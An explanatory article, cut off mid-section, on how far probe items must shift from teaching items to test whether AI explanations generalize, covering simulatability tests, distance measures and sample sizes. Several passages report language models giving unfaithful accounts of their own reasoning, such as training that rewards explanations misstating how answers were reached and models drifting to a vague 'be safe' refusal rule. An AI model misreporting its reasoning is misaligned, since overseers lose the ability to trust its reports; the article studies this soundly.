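# How Large a Distribution Shift Must Be to Test Whether Explanations Generalize

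## What the test measures and what a drop in accuracy can mean

An explanation of an AI system's decision is a sentence, highlighted passage or stated rule meant to help someone understand how the system decides. Plausible explanations are easy to produce but hard to check, because the true causes of a decision are usually hidden. Many researchers therefore judge explanations by showing people, or another model, some explained cases and then counting how many new cases they get right.

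The new cases are hard to choose. If they closely resemble the explained ones, readers may score well only because they picked up a rule of thumb that happens to work there. If they differ a lot, a low score may mean the explanation was bad, but it could also have another cause.

### The set-up

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, illustrate the basic design with a graduate admissions committee. An applicant studies earlier candidates' files and outcomes to work out how the committee decides. Suppose the committee had also given its reasons for each decision. If the reasons are good, someone who also reads them should predict the committee's next decisions better than someone who sees only the files and outcomes.

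An explainer (a person, a model or a method) writes explanations for a set of cases, called the teaching items. A recipient (a person or a model) studies these items with their answers and explanations, then answers questions about new cases, called the probe items, alone and without explanations. Comparable recipients in the no-explanation control get the same teaching items, answers and probe items, but never see an explanation.

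Recipients have to answer the probe items without explanations, because an explanation of a probe item can give away the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for a set of logical inference problems. Testers also have to restrict the form of the explanations. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, an explainer could otherwise give recipients the model's complete internals and earn a perfect score without helping any human understand the model.

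The control matters because recipients can predict some outputs without explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Given only a task description and the category names, the models scored above 70% on several datasets. The researchers had chosen items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a recipient that always gave the correct category would have scored only 50%. Without the control, a score of 70% with explanations would have looked like a success even if the explanations had contributed nothing.

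Some tests use recipients as their own control. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict a system's behavior in two phases, to see whether explanations improve their predictions. This design removes differences between groups, but people may also improve in the second phase through practice.

### Predicting the system, or getting the answer right

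Testers ask recipients either to predict the AI system's output or to make a correct decision about the world, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a machine wrote a text. How well recipients predict the output after seeing explanations is called the system's simulatability. The two tasks have different correct answers whenever the system is wrong. Someone who understands a flawed system perfectly will predict its mistakes, and will repeat them when asked for the truth unless they also notice the flaw.

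People also behave differently under the two tasks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed participants 24 plates of food and a simulated AI's explanations of its judgments about fat content. Participants who had to predict the AI's judgment trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates as examples. Those who had to judge the food themselves with the AI's advice trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, even though they caught the AI's errors better with the example plates. This reversal in trust and preference doesn't prove that accuracy would also reverse, but it is reason enough not to assume that a result from one task holds for the other.

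### A lending model and two explanations

For example, a lending model might approve a loan only if the applicant's debt is below 40% of income and the applicant has held a job for at least a year. Every applicant in the teaching items has held a job for at least five years. Explanation A mentions only the debt condition, while Explanation B mentions both conditions.

A and B both lead readers to the correct answer on every teaching item. But A conveys a surrogate rule, a simpler rule that agrees with the true one on the teaching items and differs from it on some others. Here the rules differ on applicants with low debt and less than a year in a job, whom the model rejects and A's readers approve. These applicants make up the disagreement region, the set of possible items on which the two rules give different answers.

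To find out which rule a recipient has learned, the tester must draw probe items from a process that yields some recent hires. Any such difference between the processes that generate the teaching items and the probe items is a distribution shift. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) gives a simple formal version, in which the original distribution over cases, p, becomes p(x − δ), the same distribution moved by an amount δ. The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. Moving employment down by five years produces recent hires, but moving debt by any amount in either direction produces none, so A stays perfect.

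### Explanation gain and normalized gain

Two formulas turn the comparison with the control into numbers. Write *A*<sub>exp</sub> for accuracy with explanations and *A*<sub>ctrl</sub> for the control's accuracy on the same probe items. Then:

explanation gain = *A*<sub>exp</sub> − *A*<sub>ctrl</sub>

normalized gain = (*A*<sub>exp</sub> − *A*<sub>ctrl</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>ctrl</sub>)

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use both, under slightly different names. Normalizing corrects for the fact that a control at 90% leaves only ten points to win. A value of 1 means that explanations closed the whole gap, 0 means that they did nothing, and a negative value means that they misled. (The formula assumes that 100% is within reach. If no explanation could settle some of the items, the answerability ceiling is lower and the formula understates what the explanation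 achieved.)

We can apply this to explanation A with invented numbers. The probe set has 100 applicants, 30 of them in the disagreement region. Control recipients have guessed from the teaching items that debt matters, but they haven't found the exact threshold. A few also suspect that a short job history counts against an applicant.

| Probe items | Control | Readers of A | Readers of B | Gain of A | Normalized gain of A |
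|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 outside the disagreement region | 56 right | 70 right | 70 right | +20 points | 1.00 |
| 30 inside it | 4 right | 0 right | 30 right | −13 points | −0.15 |
| All 100 | 60 right | 70 right | 100 right | +10 points | 0.25 |

Explanation A has a positive average gain, even though its readers got every recent hire wrong and did worse on them than people who had no explanation. If only three of the hundred were recent hires, A's readers would score 97% and the explanation would look excellent.

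The gain also depends on the recipient and how many examples it has already seen. Pruthi and colleagues trained a language model to judge film reviews, with and without passages that human experts had highlighted. With 600 teaching reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, a normalized gain of 0.24. With 1,200, they raised it from 81.1% to 84.0%, a normalized gain of 0.15. When the researchers used a different training method with the same highlights and 600 reviews, accuracy was 75.2%, slightly below the control.

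### Why training can favor the surrogate rule

Explanation A need not come from a careless explainer. Ordinary training can produce it.

In the usual scheme, the explainer writes an explanation, a recipient (often a model standing in for people) answers, and the explainer gets a reward that rises with the recipient's accuracy. That accuracy is measured only on the training items. If those are all applicants with long employment, A and B produce the same answers, so the accuracy reward does not favor mentioning employment. Any other part of the reward then determines which explanation scores higher. Many schemes penalize length, for example, which favors A because it is shorter.

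Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind to write explanations that help people tell human-written Reddit posts from AI rewrites. They collected 21,263 human judgments, fitted a predictor of those judgments, and froze it. They then rewarded the explainer whenever the predictor gave the correct judgment a high probability, with a small penalty for length. In a trial with 693 participants, readers of these explanations reached an estimated 63.7% accuracy, compared with 55.1% under the best competing training method.

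That is a real improvement on texts of that sort, but the trial used only new posts from the same source, with rewrites by the same AI model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the explanations point to signs of machine writing in general or to one model's habits on one forum. The trial also had no group without explanations, and participants saw an explanation with every text. It measured how well people do with help and doesn't show how well they would do alone afterwards.

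*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of tie in language models trained to state rules for when they refuse a request. The training rewarded rules that fitted the models' actual behavior. The paper notes that if a model complies with every request in the training set, a vague rule can score as well as a specific one, because no request tests what the rule says about refusals. This happened with Qwen3-8B, which seldom refuses. In naive versions of the training, models often drifted toward reporting "be safe" as their rule for everything. The paper recommends adding both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. For the lending model, the equivalent is adding recent hires.

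A related failure can occur without a gap in the data. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies training in which the rewarded responses solve the task correctly but their explanations misstate how the model reached the answer. Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself reveal whether the explanations are accurate.

### Five causes of a drop

Suppose recipients score 100% on applicants like the teaching ones and 75% on a new set. What went wrong?

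If the explanation did convey a surrogate rule, A's readers approve recent hires with low debt, whom the model rejects. Their errors then cluster in the region where the rule and the model disagree, and this clustering is better evidence of a surrogate rule than the size of the drop in accuracy.

Accuracy can also drop because the new items are harder for everyone. For example, if applicants' debts are spread over six accounts and add up to 39% or 41% of income, B's readers may know the right rule and still get the sums wrong. The control's accuracy should fall too, which is another reason to include a control. Harder items can lower the normalized gain without changing the explanation gain. If the control drops from 80% to 65% and B's readers drop from 100% to 85%, the explanation gain stays at 20 points, but the normalized gain falls from 1.00 to 0.57.

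Real results are often ambiguous in this way. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained language models to write out reasoning from which a second model could tell whether a hint in the prompt had swayed the answer. The second model's score, which combines hits and false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer. The training may have taught something narrow, or, as Hase and Potts suggest, language models may handle negation badly, so that hints of the form "not this one" are difficult whatever the training.

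Recipients also cannot answer some items from what they were given. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, and the probe item is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation is fine, but it doesn't include what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. In lending, the equivalent is an applicant who earns in one currency and owes in another. The model applies an exchange rate that neither A nor B gives the recipient.

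The explained model may err or behave inconsistently on the new items. Say the lending model misreads hire dates in one format and so approves some recent hires. B's readers predict rejection and lose points, although B states the policy correctly. A better explanation could in principle describe this error, because it is regular. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar error in Gemma-3-27B, which misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers also found behavior with no such pattern, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They filtered those cases out because they didn't expect any reader to predict them. If the lending model approves a given borderline file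 seven times in ten, nobody can predict its decision on that file with better than 70% accuracy, however good the explanation.

Finally, the drop may be sampling noise. With 100 independent answers on each set, a fall from 80% to 70% could be due to chance alone, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. Normalized gain is even more sensitive to noise when the control group scores high. If the control group scores 95%, a two-point change in the other group's score changes the normalized gain by 0.4.

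A positive control, an explanation already known to be good, helps with several of these problems at once. If its readers also fail, the likely cause is the items, the model or the sample rather than the explanation under test. B is the positive control for A, provided the tester knows the lending model's rule.

### How far to shift

The shift can therefore be too small or too large. If the probe applicants have nine years of employment instead of five, A's readers will get them all right. Both A's and B's readers will fail on applicants with foreign debts. An applicant with 20% debt and eight months in a job separates the two explanations, and B's readers can still answer correctly. Mayne and colleagues warn against both errors and use probe items that differ from the original in at most two features. A tester can also build a shift ladder, a series of probe sets each further from the teaching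 items than the last, and see where accuracy drops.

In the lending case, the right shift is obvious because the example states the true rule. A tester working with a real model doesn't know the rule and can't locate the disagreement region. The tester still has to decide how large the shift must be to expose a surrogate rule nobody has identified, and how small it must stay for a reader with a good explanation to be able to answer.

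## Ways to measure the distance between teaching and probe items

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes two ways to measure the size of a shift. One is to measure how much more error a model makes on the probe items than on the teaching items. The other is to compare the two sets of items directly, using a formula that does not depend on how well anyone does on them.

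Measuring a shift by the extra error it causes is circular when the goal is to test explanations. If testers define the size of a shift as the drop in recipients' accuracy, every large drop comes from a large shift by definition, and nobody can ask whether an explanation failed on a shift it should have survived. The remaining option is to compare the teaching and probe items directly. Many formulas exist for this, but most were devised for other purposes, such as choosing training data or detecting when a deployed model receives unfamiliar inputs.

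Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that testers have to specify both the type and the degree of a shift, since no model can cope with every type at once. Testers of explanations likewise need to identify the type of shift before they measure its size.

### Changed items and changed answers

Between teaching and testing, the items can change, or the right answers to the same items can change. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a pure change of items formally. Write *X* for an item and *Y* for its right answer. Then:

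P<sub>teach</sub>(*X*) ≠ P<sub>probe</sub>(*X*), but P<sub>teach</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = P<sub>probe</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

Here P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of each answer to a given item. The recent hires in the lending example fit this definition because they are new to the recipient, but the lending model would always have rejected them. Machine-learning researchers usually call this covariate shift.

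Concept shift occurs if the bank retrains its model in March and the debt limit falls from 40% of income to 35%. An applicant with 37% debt and six years in a job is approved in February, but the same applicant is rejected in April. Explanation B was perfect in February but gives the wrong answer in April, and no explanation of the February model could have done better. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) distinguishes both kinds of shift from label shift, in which the mix of answers changes, say from 60% approvals to 20%.

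A formula that compares only the items cannot detect a change in the model's answers. If the February and April applicants were the same hundred people, the distance would be zero even if the model answered differently about them in April. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), a survey of distance measures for text, points out that detecting such a change requires labelled cases from the new set. Explanation testers can usually get these by querying the model again, and they can avoid the problem by freezing the model before they collect any items.

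With labels, a tester can also split a drop in accuracy into parts by cause. The evaluation of TabPFN v2 (a model that makes predictions from tables) does this in three steps. It moves from the teaching items to the items common to both sets while keeping the old answers, then switches to the new answers, and finally moves to the probe items. Accuracy lost in the second step comes from changed answers, and the rest comes from changed items. The method can't be used if the two sets have no items in common.

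Whether a shift counts as a change in the items or in the answers depends on what the recipient can see. If the forms showed only debt, a recipient would find that 20% debt used to mean approval and now sometimes means rejection, although the model never changed. The recipient would see this as a change in the answers, while the bank's full records would show a change only in the items. Testers therefore need to apply the definition to the complete input that the model receives.

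### Comparing two items

Hamming distance is the simplest measure. It counts the features on which two items differ:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = number of features *j* for which *x<sub>j</sub>* ≠ *x*′<sub>*j*</sub>

One way to measure the distance between a teaching item and a probe item is to count the features that differ. This requires items with a fixed list of features, which a loan form has and a paragraph of prose doesn't. Mayne and colleagues in effect limit this distance by allowing at most two changed features in their probe items. The measure's weakness is that it counts every difference equally. A change in debt from 39% to 41% flips the lending model's decision, but it counts the same as a change from 10% to 12%, or a change of surname.

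For free text, testers usually turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine distance then compares the directions of two embeddings, *u* and *v*:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

One measure is the cosine distance between the items' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each text. The distance is 0 when the two lists point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It works on any text, but the result depends on the embedding model. Because an embedding reflects the overall meaning of a text, two loan applications that differ only in "eight months" and "eight years" may be very close together.

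To find out how far a probe item lies from the teaching items as a group, testers can average its distance to the *k* nearest of them:

*d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest teaching items)

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) uses cosine distance and *k* = 100. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) uses straight-line distance between embeddings and explains how the choice of *k* affects the result. Setting *k* = 1 tests whether the teaching set contains a near-duplicate of the new item, while a large *k* measures how far the item lies from a whole region of familiar cases. In many explanation tests *k* has to be small, because someone who has studied ten explained cases doesn't have a hundred neighbors to average over. Averaging also doesn't correct flaws in the underlying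 distance measure. For example, a recent hire with low debt may be measured as very close to many low-debt applicants with long careers.

### Comparing two sets

Total variation compares the two processes that generate the items. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of item *x* among the teaching items and *q*(*x*) its probability among the probe items, then:

TV = ½ × (sum over all *x* of |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|)

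Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Calculating it requires a probability for every possible item. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) puts the sample needed to estimate it at roughly *n* / log *n* for *n* possible items. A loan form with 1,000 names, 100 towns, 100 debt levels and 50 lengths of employment allows 500 million different applicants, so the sample would need to be about 25 million. In practice a tester would first group the items by a few features, which requires deciding which features matter before measuring the distance.

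Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence gives extra weight to probe items that are rare among the teaching items:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = sum over all *x* of *q*(*x*) × ln(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

The order of the two distributions matters. If applicants are compared by employment alone, and all teaching applicants have long careers while 30% of probe applicants are recent hires, KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is infinite because recent hires have probability zero in the teaching set. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of programs that detect AI-written text, chose the direction that emphasizes uncovered cases because a detector is likely to fail on them. It avoided infinite values by fitting bell curves to the embeddings, but the answer depends partly on how well those curves fit.

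Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't need any overlap between the sets. The tester picks a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two items, and computes:

MMD² = (mean similarity within the teaching set) + (mean similarity within the probe set) − 2 × (mean similarity across the sets)

If both sets come from the same process, pairs across the sets are about as similar as pairs within them, so the result is close to zero. The method's main weakness is that the kernel determines which differences count, but the method has no rule for choosing one.

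The last of these measures uses a classifier. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the procedure. Label every teaching item 0 and every probe item 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part of the mixture and see how often it can tell on the other part which set an item came from. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means that it found no difference. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) gives the conversion of its error rate *ε* into a distance, the proxy A-distance:

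*d*<sub>A</sub> = 2(1 − 2*ε*)

A classifier error of 0.5 gives a distance of 0, and an error of 0 gives the maximum, 2. For the best possible classifier, the distance equals twice the total variation. A weak classifier, or one trained on too few items, makes the sets look closer than they are.

But a good classifier will use any clue that works. If the probe forms carry a new date stamp, the classifier can use it to separate the sets perfectly, and the distance is 2 whatever else is on the forms. Since 2 is the maximum, a new date stamp gets the same score as an entirely new population of applicants. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* also notes that many distances have no built-in threshold between "similar" and "dissimilar".

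### New combinations of familiar parts

A reader who fails on probe items about recent hires might fairly object that the teaching items never included any. One way to avoid this objection is to keep every part of the items familiar and change only how the parts are combined. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates the difference with strings of letters. For a model trained on APPL, PALP is a new arrangement of known letters, whereas APPY contains a letter, Y, that was not in the training string.

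In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into two numbers. They call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same atoms, but the test set pairs "who" with producing instead of directing.

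To compare the frequencies *p<sub>k</sub>* in the teaching set with the frequencies *q<sub>k</sub>* in the probe set, they use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of overlap:

*C<sub>α</sub>* = sum over *k* of *p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup>* × *q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

Atom divergence is 1 − *C*<sub>0.5</sub>, computed on the atoms, and compound divergence is 1 − *C*<sub>0.1</sub>, computed on weighted counts of the compounds. The small exponent for compounds makes a combination count as largely familiar if it occurs in the teaching set at all. For example, if a test consists of a single combination that makes up one in a thousand teaching items, the divergence is 0.50 with an exponent of 0.1, compared with 0.97 with an exponent of 0.5.

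Keysers and colleagues look for splits with the highest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Ordinary splits have little compound divergence. On their dataset of generated film questions, a random split has a compound divergence of 0.000. Training on short questions and testing on long ones raises it only to 0.062, and the atom divergence, at 0.047, is over the limit. Their own splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.70 with an atom divergence of 0.020.

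The lending example shows why this suits explanations. Suppose half the teaching applicants have low debt and long careers, and the other half have high debt and short careers. In the probe set, half have low debt and short careers, and half have high debt and long careers. Atom divergence is 0, and compound divergence on these pairs is 1. Both explanations fit every teaching item. On the probe items, A's readers score 50% because they wrongly approve all the applicants with low debt and short careers, while B's readers score 100%. Unfamiliarity with short careers can't explain the errors, because half the teaching applicants had them.

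The method needs items whose parts are known, and Keysers and colleagues get these by generating every question from rules. Questions written by people don't come with a record of their parts. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) partly solves this problem for tasks that translate a question into a formal query. It defines the compounds on the query alone, so it doesn't measure differences in how the questions are worded.

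### How varied the questions are that an explanation answers

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, start from the explanation instead of the teaching set. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader can infer its answer about penguins too. The researchers have a language model write several related questions for each explanation, drop those that the explanation doesn't settle, and measure how different the remaining ones are from each other:

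simulation generality = 1 − (mean similarity over all pairs of remaining questions)

The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" should score higher than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it can be used to answer a wider range of questions. Similarity can be measured by the cosine similarity of embeddings, the overlap in word sequences (BLEU) or the share of words in common (Jaccard). The score depends heavily on the measure. On one question-answering dataset, the same generated questions scored 0.73 with BLEU, 0.66 with Jaccard and 0.30 with cosine similarity.

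Generality measures how varied the questions are, not how far they are from the explained item. A batch of near-identical questions on a remote topic would score low. Generality doesn't measure truth either, since "the bank approves everyone" gives an answer for every application whether or not it is true. Chen and colleagues therefore report a separate score, precision, for the share of questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's output. Explanations A and B both give an answer for every application, so their generality is identical on any given set of questions. Their precision can differ only if the questions include low-debt recent hires. Giving the applicants more varied names would raise the generality of both explanations without testing either one.

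### Two shifts of the lending example

Running the measures on two shifts shows the problem with names. The teaching items describe 100 applicants, each in a sentence such as "Maria Lopez from Leeds has debts of 20 percent and a job held for 72 months." Each sentence is based on a form with four features (name, town, debt and length of employment).

The first probe set gives all 100 applicants names and towns that do not occur among the teaching items, and leaves debt and employment unchanged. For example, Maria Lopez from Leeds becomes Ingrid Olsen from Bergen. The second set keeps the names, towns and debts but changes the time in their current job to eight months for 30 low-debt applicants. In Maria Lopez's entry, only "72" changes, to "8".

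Ingrid's form differs from the original on two features, and Maria's altered form differs on one. For cosine distance, an embedding that only records which words occur is enough. The original sentence has 16 different words. Ingrid's version shares 13 of them, which gives a distance of 1 − 13/16, or 0.19. Maria's altered version shares 15, which gives 0.06.

For the proxy A-distance, the best classifier recognizes every new name in the first set, so its error is 0. In the second set, it recognizes only the 30 recent hires. The other 70 probe applicants also appear in the teaching set, so it gets half of those cases wrong, and its overall error is 0.35.

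| | New names and towns | Shorter employment |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance, one changed applicant | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine distance, one changed applicant | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Proxy A-distance, whole set | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy of A's readers | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy of B's readers | 100% | 100% |

All three measures rate the change of names and towns as at least twice as large as the other shift, even though that change can't be used to tell a bad explanation from a good one. If all 100 applicants became recent hires, the proxy A-distance still wouldn't show which shift is the better test, because it would be 2 for both.

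Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a formula that explains the result. When the right answers stay the same, a predictor's drop in accuracy depends only on its mistake region, the set of items it gets wrong:

drop in accuracy = (share of probe items in the mistake region) − (share of teaching items in it)

For someone who follows explanation A, the mistake region is the disagreement region. The new names put no applicants into it, while the new employment lengths put 30% of them there. Total variation adds up changes over all possible items, whether or not they are in the mistake region. Two shifts with the same total variation can therefore have opposite effects, with one lowering accuracy by moving items into the region and the other raising it by moving items out.

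Names and towns are irrelevant here only because the lending model ignores them. If the model marked down applicants from certain towns, the first probe set might expose a flaw missing from both explanations. A tester who doesn't know the model's rule can't assume a shift is cosmetic just because it looks cosmetic.

### How well distances predict a drop in accuracy

The studies that compare these measures are about machine-learning models given new data, not recipients who have read explanations, so they apply to recipients only by analogy. But they show whether the names-and-towns problem occurs outside invented examples.

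Nguyen and colleagues tested distance-based alarms on 14 real shifts, half of which they classed as harmless because accuracy fell by less than about five points or rose. Alarms based on nearest-neighbor distance and on MMD caught most of the harmful shifts, but each also went off almost every time on five of the seven harmless ones, including data on adult incomes, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The researchers' own detector did better overall but still gave a false alarm almost every time on a bank's marketing data. They argue that no monitor that uses only the features can avoid such errors entirely.

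Kashyap and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 12 measures and 130 pairings of text collections. They correlated each distance with the accuracy that a language model lost when it moved from one collection to the other. These are four of the measures:

| Measure | Tagging parts of speech | Recognizing names | Judging sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
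| KL divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. The proxy A-distance was the most consistent, but a correlation of about 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Cosine distance, perhaps the most popular of the four, was close to useless. On name recognition, changing the kernel raised MMD's correlation from 0.22 to 0.50.

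Some of the scatter is unrelated to distance. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) points out that accuracy also falls when the new texts are harder. Divergence predicted the raw drop in accuracy less well than it predicted how far a model fell short of one trained on the new texts.

Recent results are more extreme in both directions. *TabMF* (Kamel, Atienza et al., 2026) embedded whole datasets, including the answers, and compared the cosine distances with published accuracy drops on nine tasks. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the best embedding model and −0.15 with the worst. Cosine distance can evidently work very well with the right embedding, and it can also detect changed answers when the answers are embedded. But with only nine tasks, correlations of up to about 0.7 can arise by chance, so the correlations of around 0.6 for two of the seven embedding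 models may be due to chance.

The *Detecting the Machine* benchmark trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from other language models. Contrary to what one would expect, detectors tended to lose less performance on text that was more distant from ChatGPT's. The correlations between distance and lost performance ranged from −0.30 to −0.44 across KL divergence and two other distances. One detector lost 0.085 on the model whose text was closest to ChatGPT's and 0.053 on the most distant one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that closer text is harder for detectors. It is better evidence that these distances, at least in that embedding, did not predict difficulty.

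How well a distance predicts a drop in performance depends on which aspect of the data it describes. In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), changing the mix of image classes in the training data by up to 0.29 nats of KL divergence lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Adding noise to the images lowered it by about 20 points at the highest setting, but a divergence computed on the class mix doesn't change when noise is added. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) studied AI-controlled traffic lights and found that performance fell as the pattern of traffic across signal phases moved further from the training pattern. Performance also fell when only the number of vehicles rose or fell from the training level, although the phase pattern stayed the same. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH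 Distance* (2025), also on AI-controlled traffic lights, built a distance specifically for traffic counts that predicted delays considerably better than KL divergence did. Some of that advantage may come from finer data, because it used five-minute counts and the KL version used hourly ones.

Distances for single items can help identify which items a network will get wrong, even when they are a poor measure of the shift as a whole. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to find cancer in tissue images from one hospital and tested it on images from another. At *k* = 10, the median distance to the training images (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. But the distance differed little between hospitals. Among correctly classified images at *k* = 1,000, the median was 0.18 for unseen images from the first hospital and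 0.19 for images from the second.

Yax and colleagues come closest to the problem of surrogate rules. They trained ten language models to predict, before answering a factual question, how likely they were to get it right. A model can predict this well just by estimating how consistently it would give the same answer, because consistent answers are usually correct. This shortcut fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. On new arithmetic questions similar to the training questions, one model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with its true accuracy and at 0.84 with its consistency. When the researchers trained the same model on medical questions and tested it on medical topics it had not trained on, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Testing only on questions close to the training data would have missed the shortcut.

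## What theory says about the size a shift must have

A probe set can expose a surrogate rule only through items in the disagreement region, because the surrogate gives the right answer everywhere else. A shift is therefore too small if it puts too few items in that region.

### Catching a single error

Suppose a share *d* of the items from the probe process lies in the disagreement region, and the tester draws *n* items independently. The chance of drawing at least one item from the region is:

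1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *d* is 5%, 59 items give a 95% chance of including at least one. If *d* is 1%, the same chance requires 299 items, and for small *d* the number is roughly 3/*d*. With new names and towns, *d* is zero for explanation A, so a million applicants would be no better than ten.

### Measuring a loss of gain

One item is enough only if recipients never slip. If B's readers sometimes add up debts wrongly, a single wrong answer about a recent hire proves little. The tester then has to show that the explanation gain is smaller on the shifted items than on new items that resemble the teaching ones. As long as the gain outside the region stays the same:

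loss of gain = *d* × (gain outside the region − gain inside it)

In the lending example, A's gain was +20 points outside the region and −13 inside, so the shift reduces the gain by about a third of *d*. With 30% recent hires, the gain falls by 10 points. The accuracy of A's readers falls by 30 points, but the control group's accuracy also falls by 20, from 80% to 60%, because many control recipients make the same mistakes.

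Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference *δ* between two groups that answer the same items. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is:

*n* = 7.85 × *v* / *δ*²

Here *v* is the variance, from item to item, of one group's score minus the other's. A loss of gain compares two sets of different items, and each gain has its own noise. If the noise is about equal, each set needs:

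*n* = 7.85 × 2*v* / (loss of gain)²

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured *v* for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most tests it was close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, which makes it about 0.2 at 72%. Nobody should expect readers and controls to match this exactly, but it is a reasonable first guess. For explanation A it gives these numbers:

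| Share of probe items in the region | Items for a 95% chance of at least one | Loss of gain | Items per set to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.7 points | about 11,300 |
| 10% | 29 | 3.3 points | about 2,800 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 points | about 310 |
| 100% | 1 | 33.3 points | about 30 |

Halving the share of relevant cases in the probe set quadruples the sample size needed. A tester who suspects that employment matters should therefore fill the probe set with recent hires instead of relying on the few that a large random sample would include.

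The required sample size also depends on how similarly the two groups answer. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) works out a case with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between the two groups' answers. Detecting the difference takes 1,028 items, whereas Wang's rule of thumb, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.5, gives about 730. Kotawala also warns that two common programs and a textbook formula return the sample size for one group, so users who multiply it by one minus the correlation get 515, about half the right number.

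Asking each question several times can reduce the noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. This helps with language models because Wang found that the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. Human participants remember their earlier answers, so a tester has to recruit more people instead.

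Tests with related items need more of them. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the test would need nine times as many items for the same precision. A tester who makes 300 recent hires by altering 10 original applicants may have the same problem.

### Looking for rival rules

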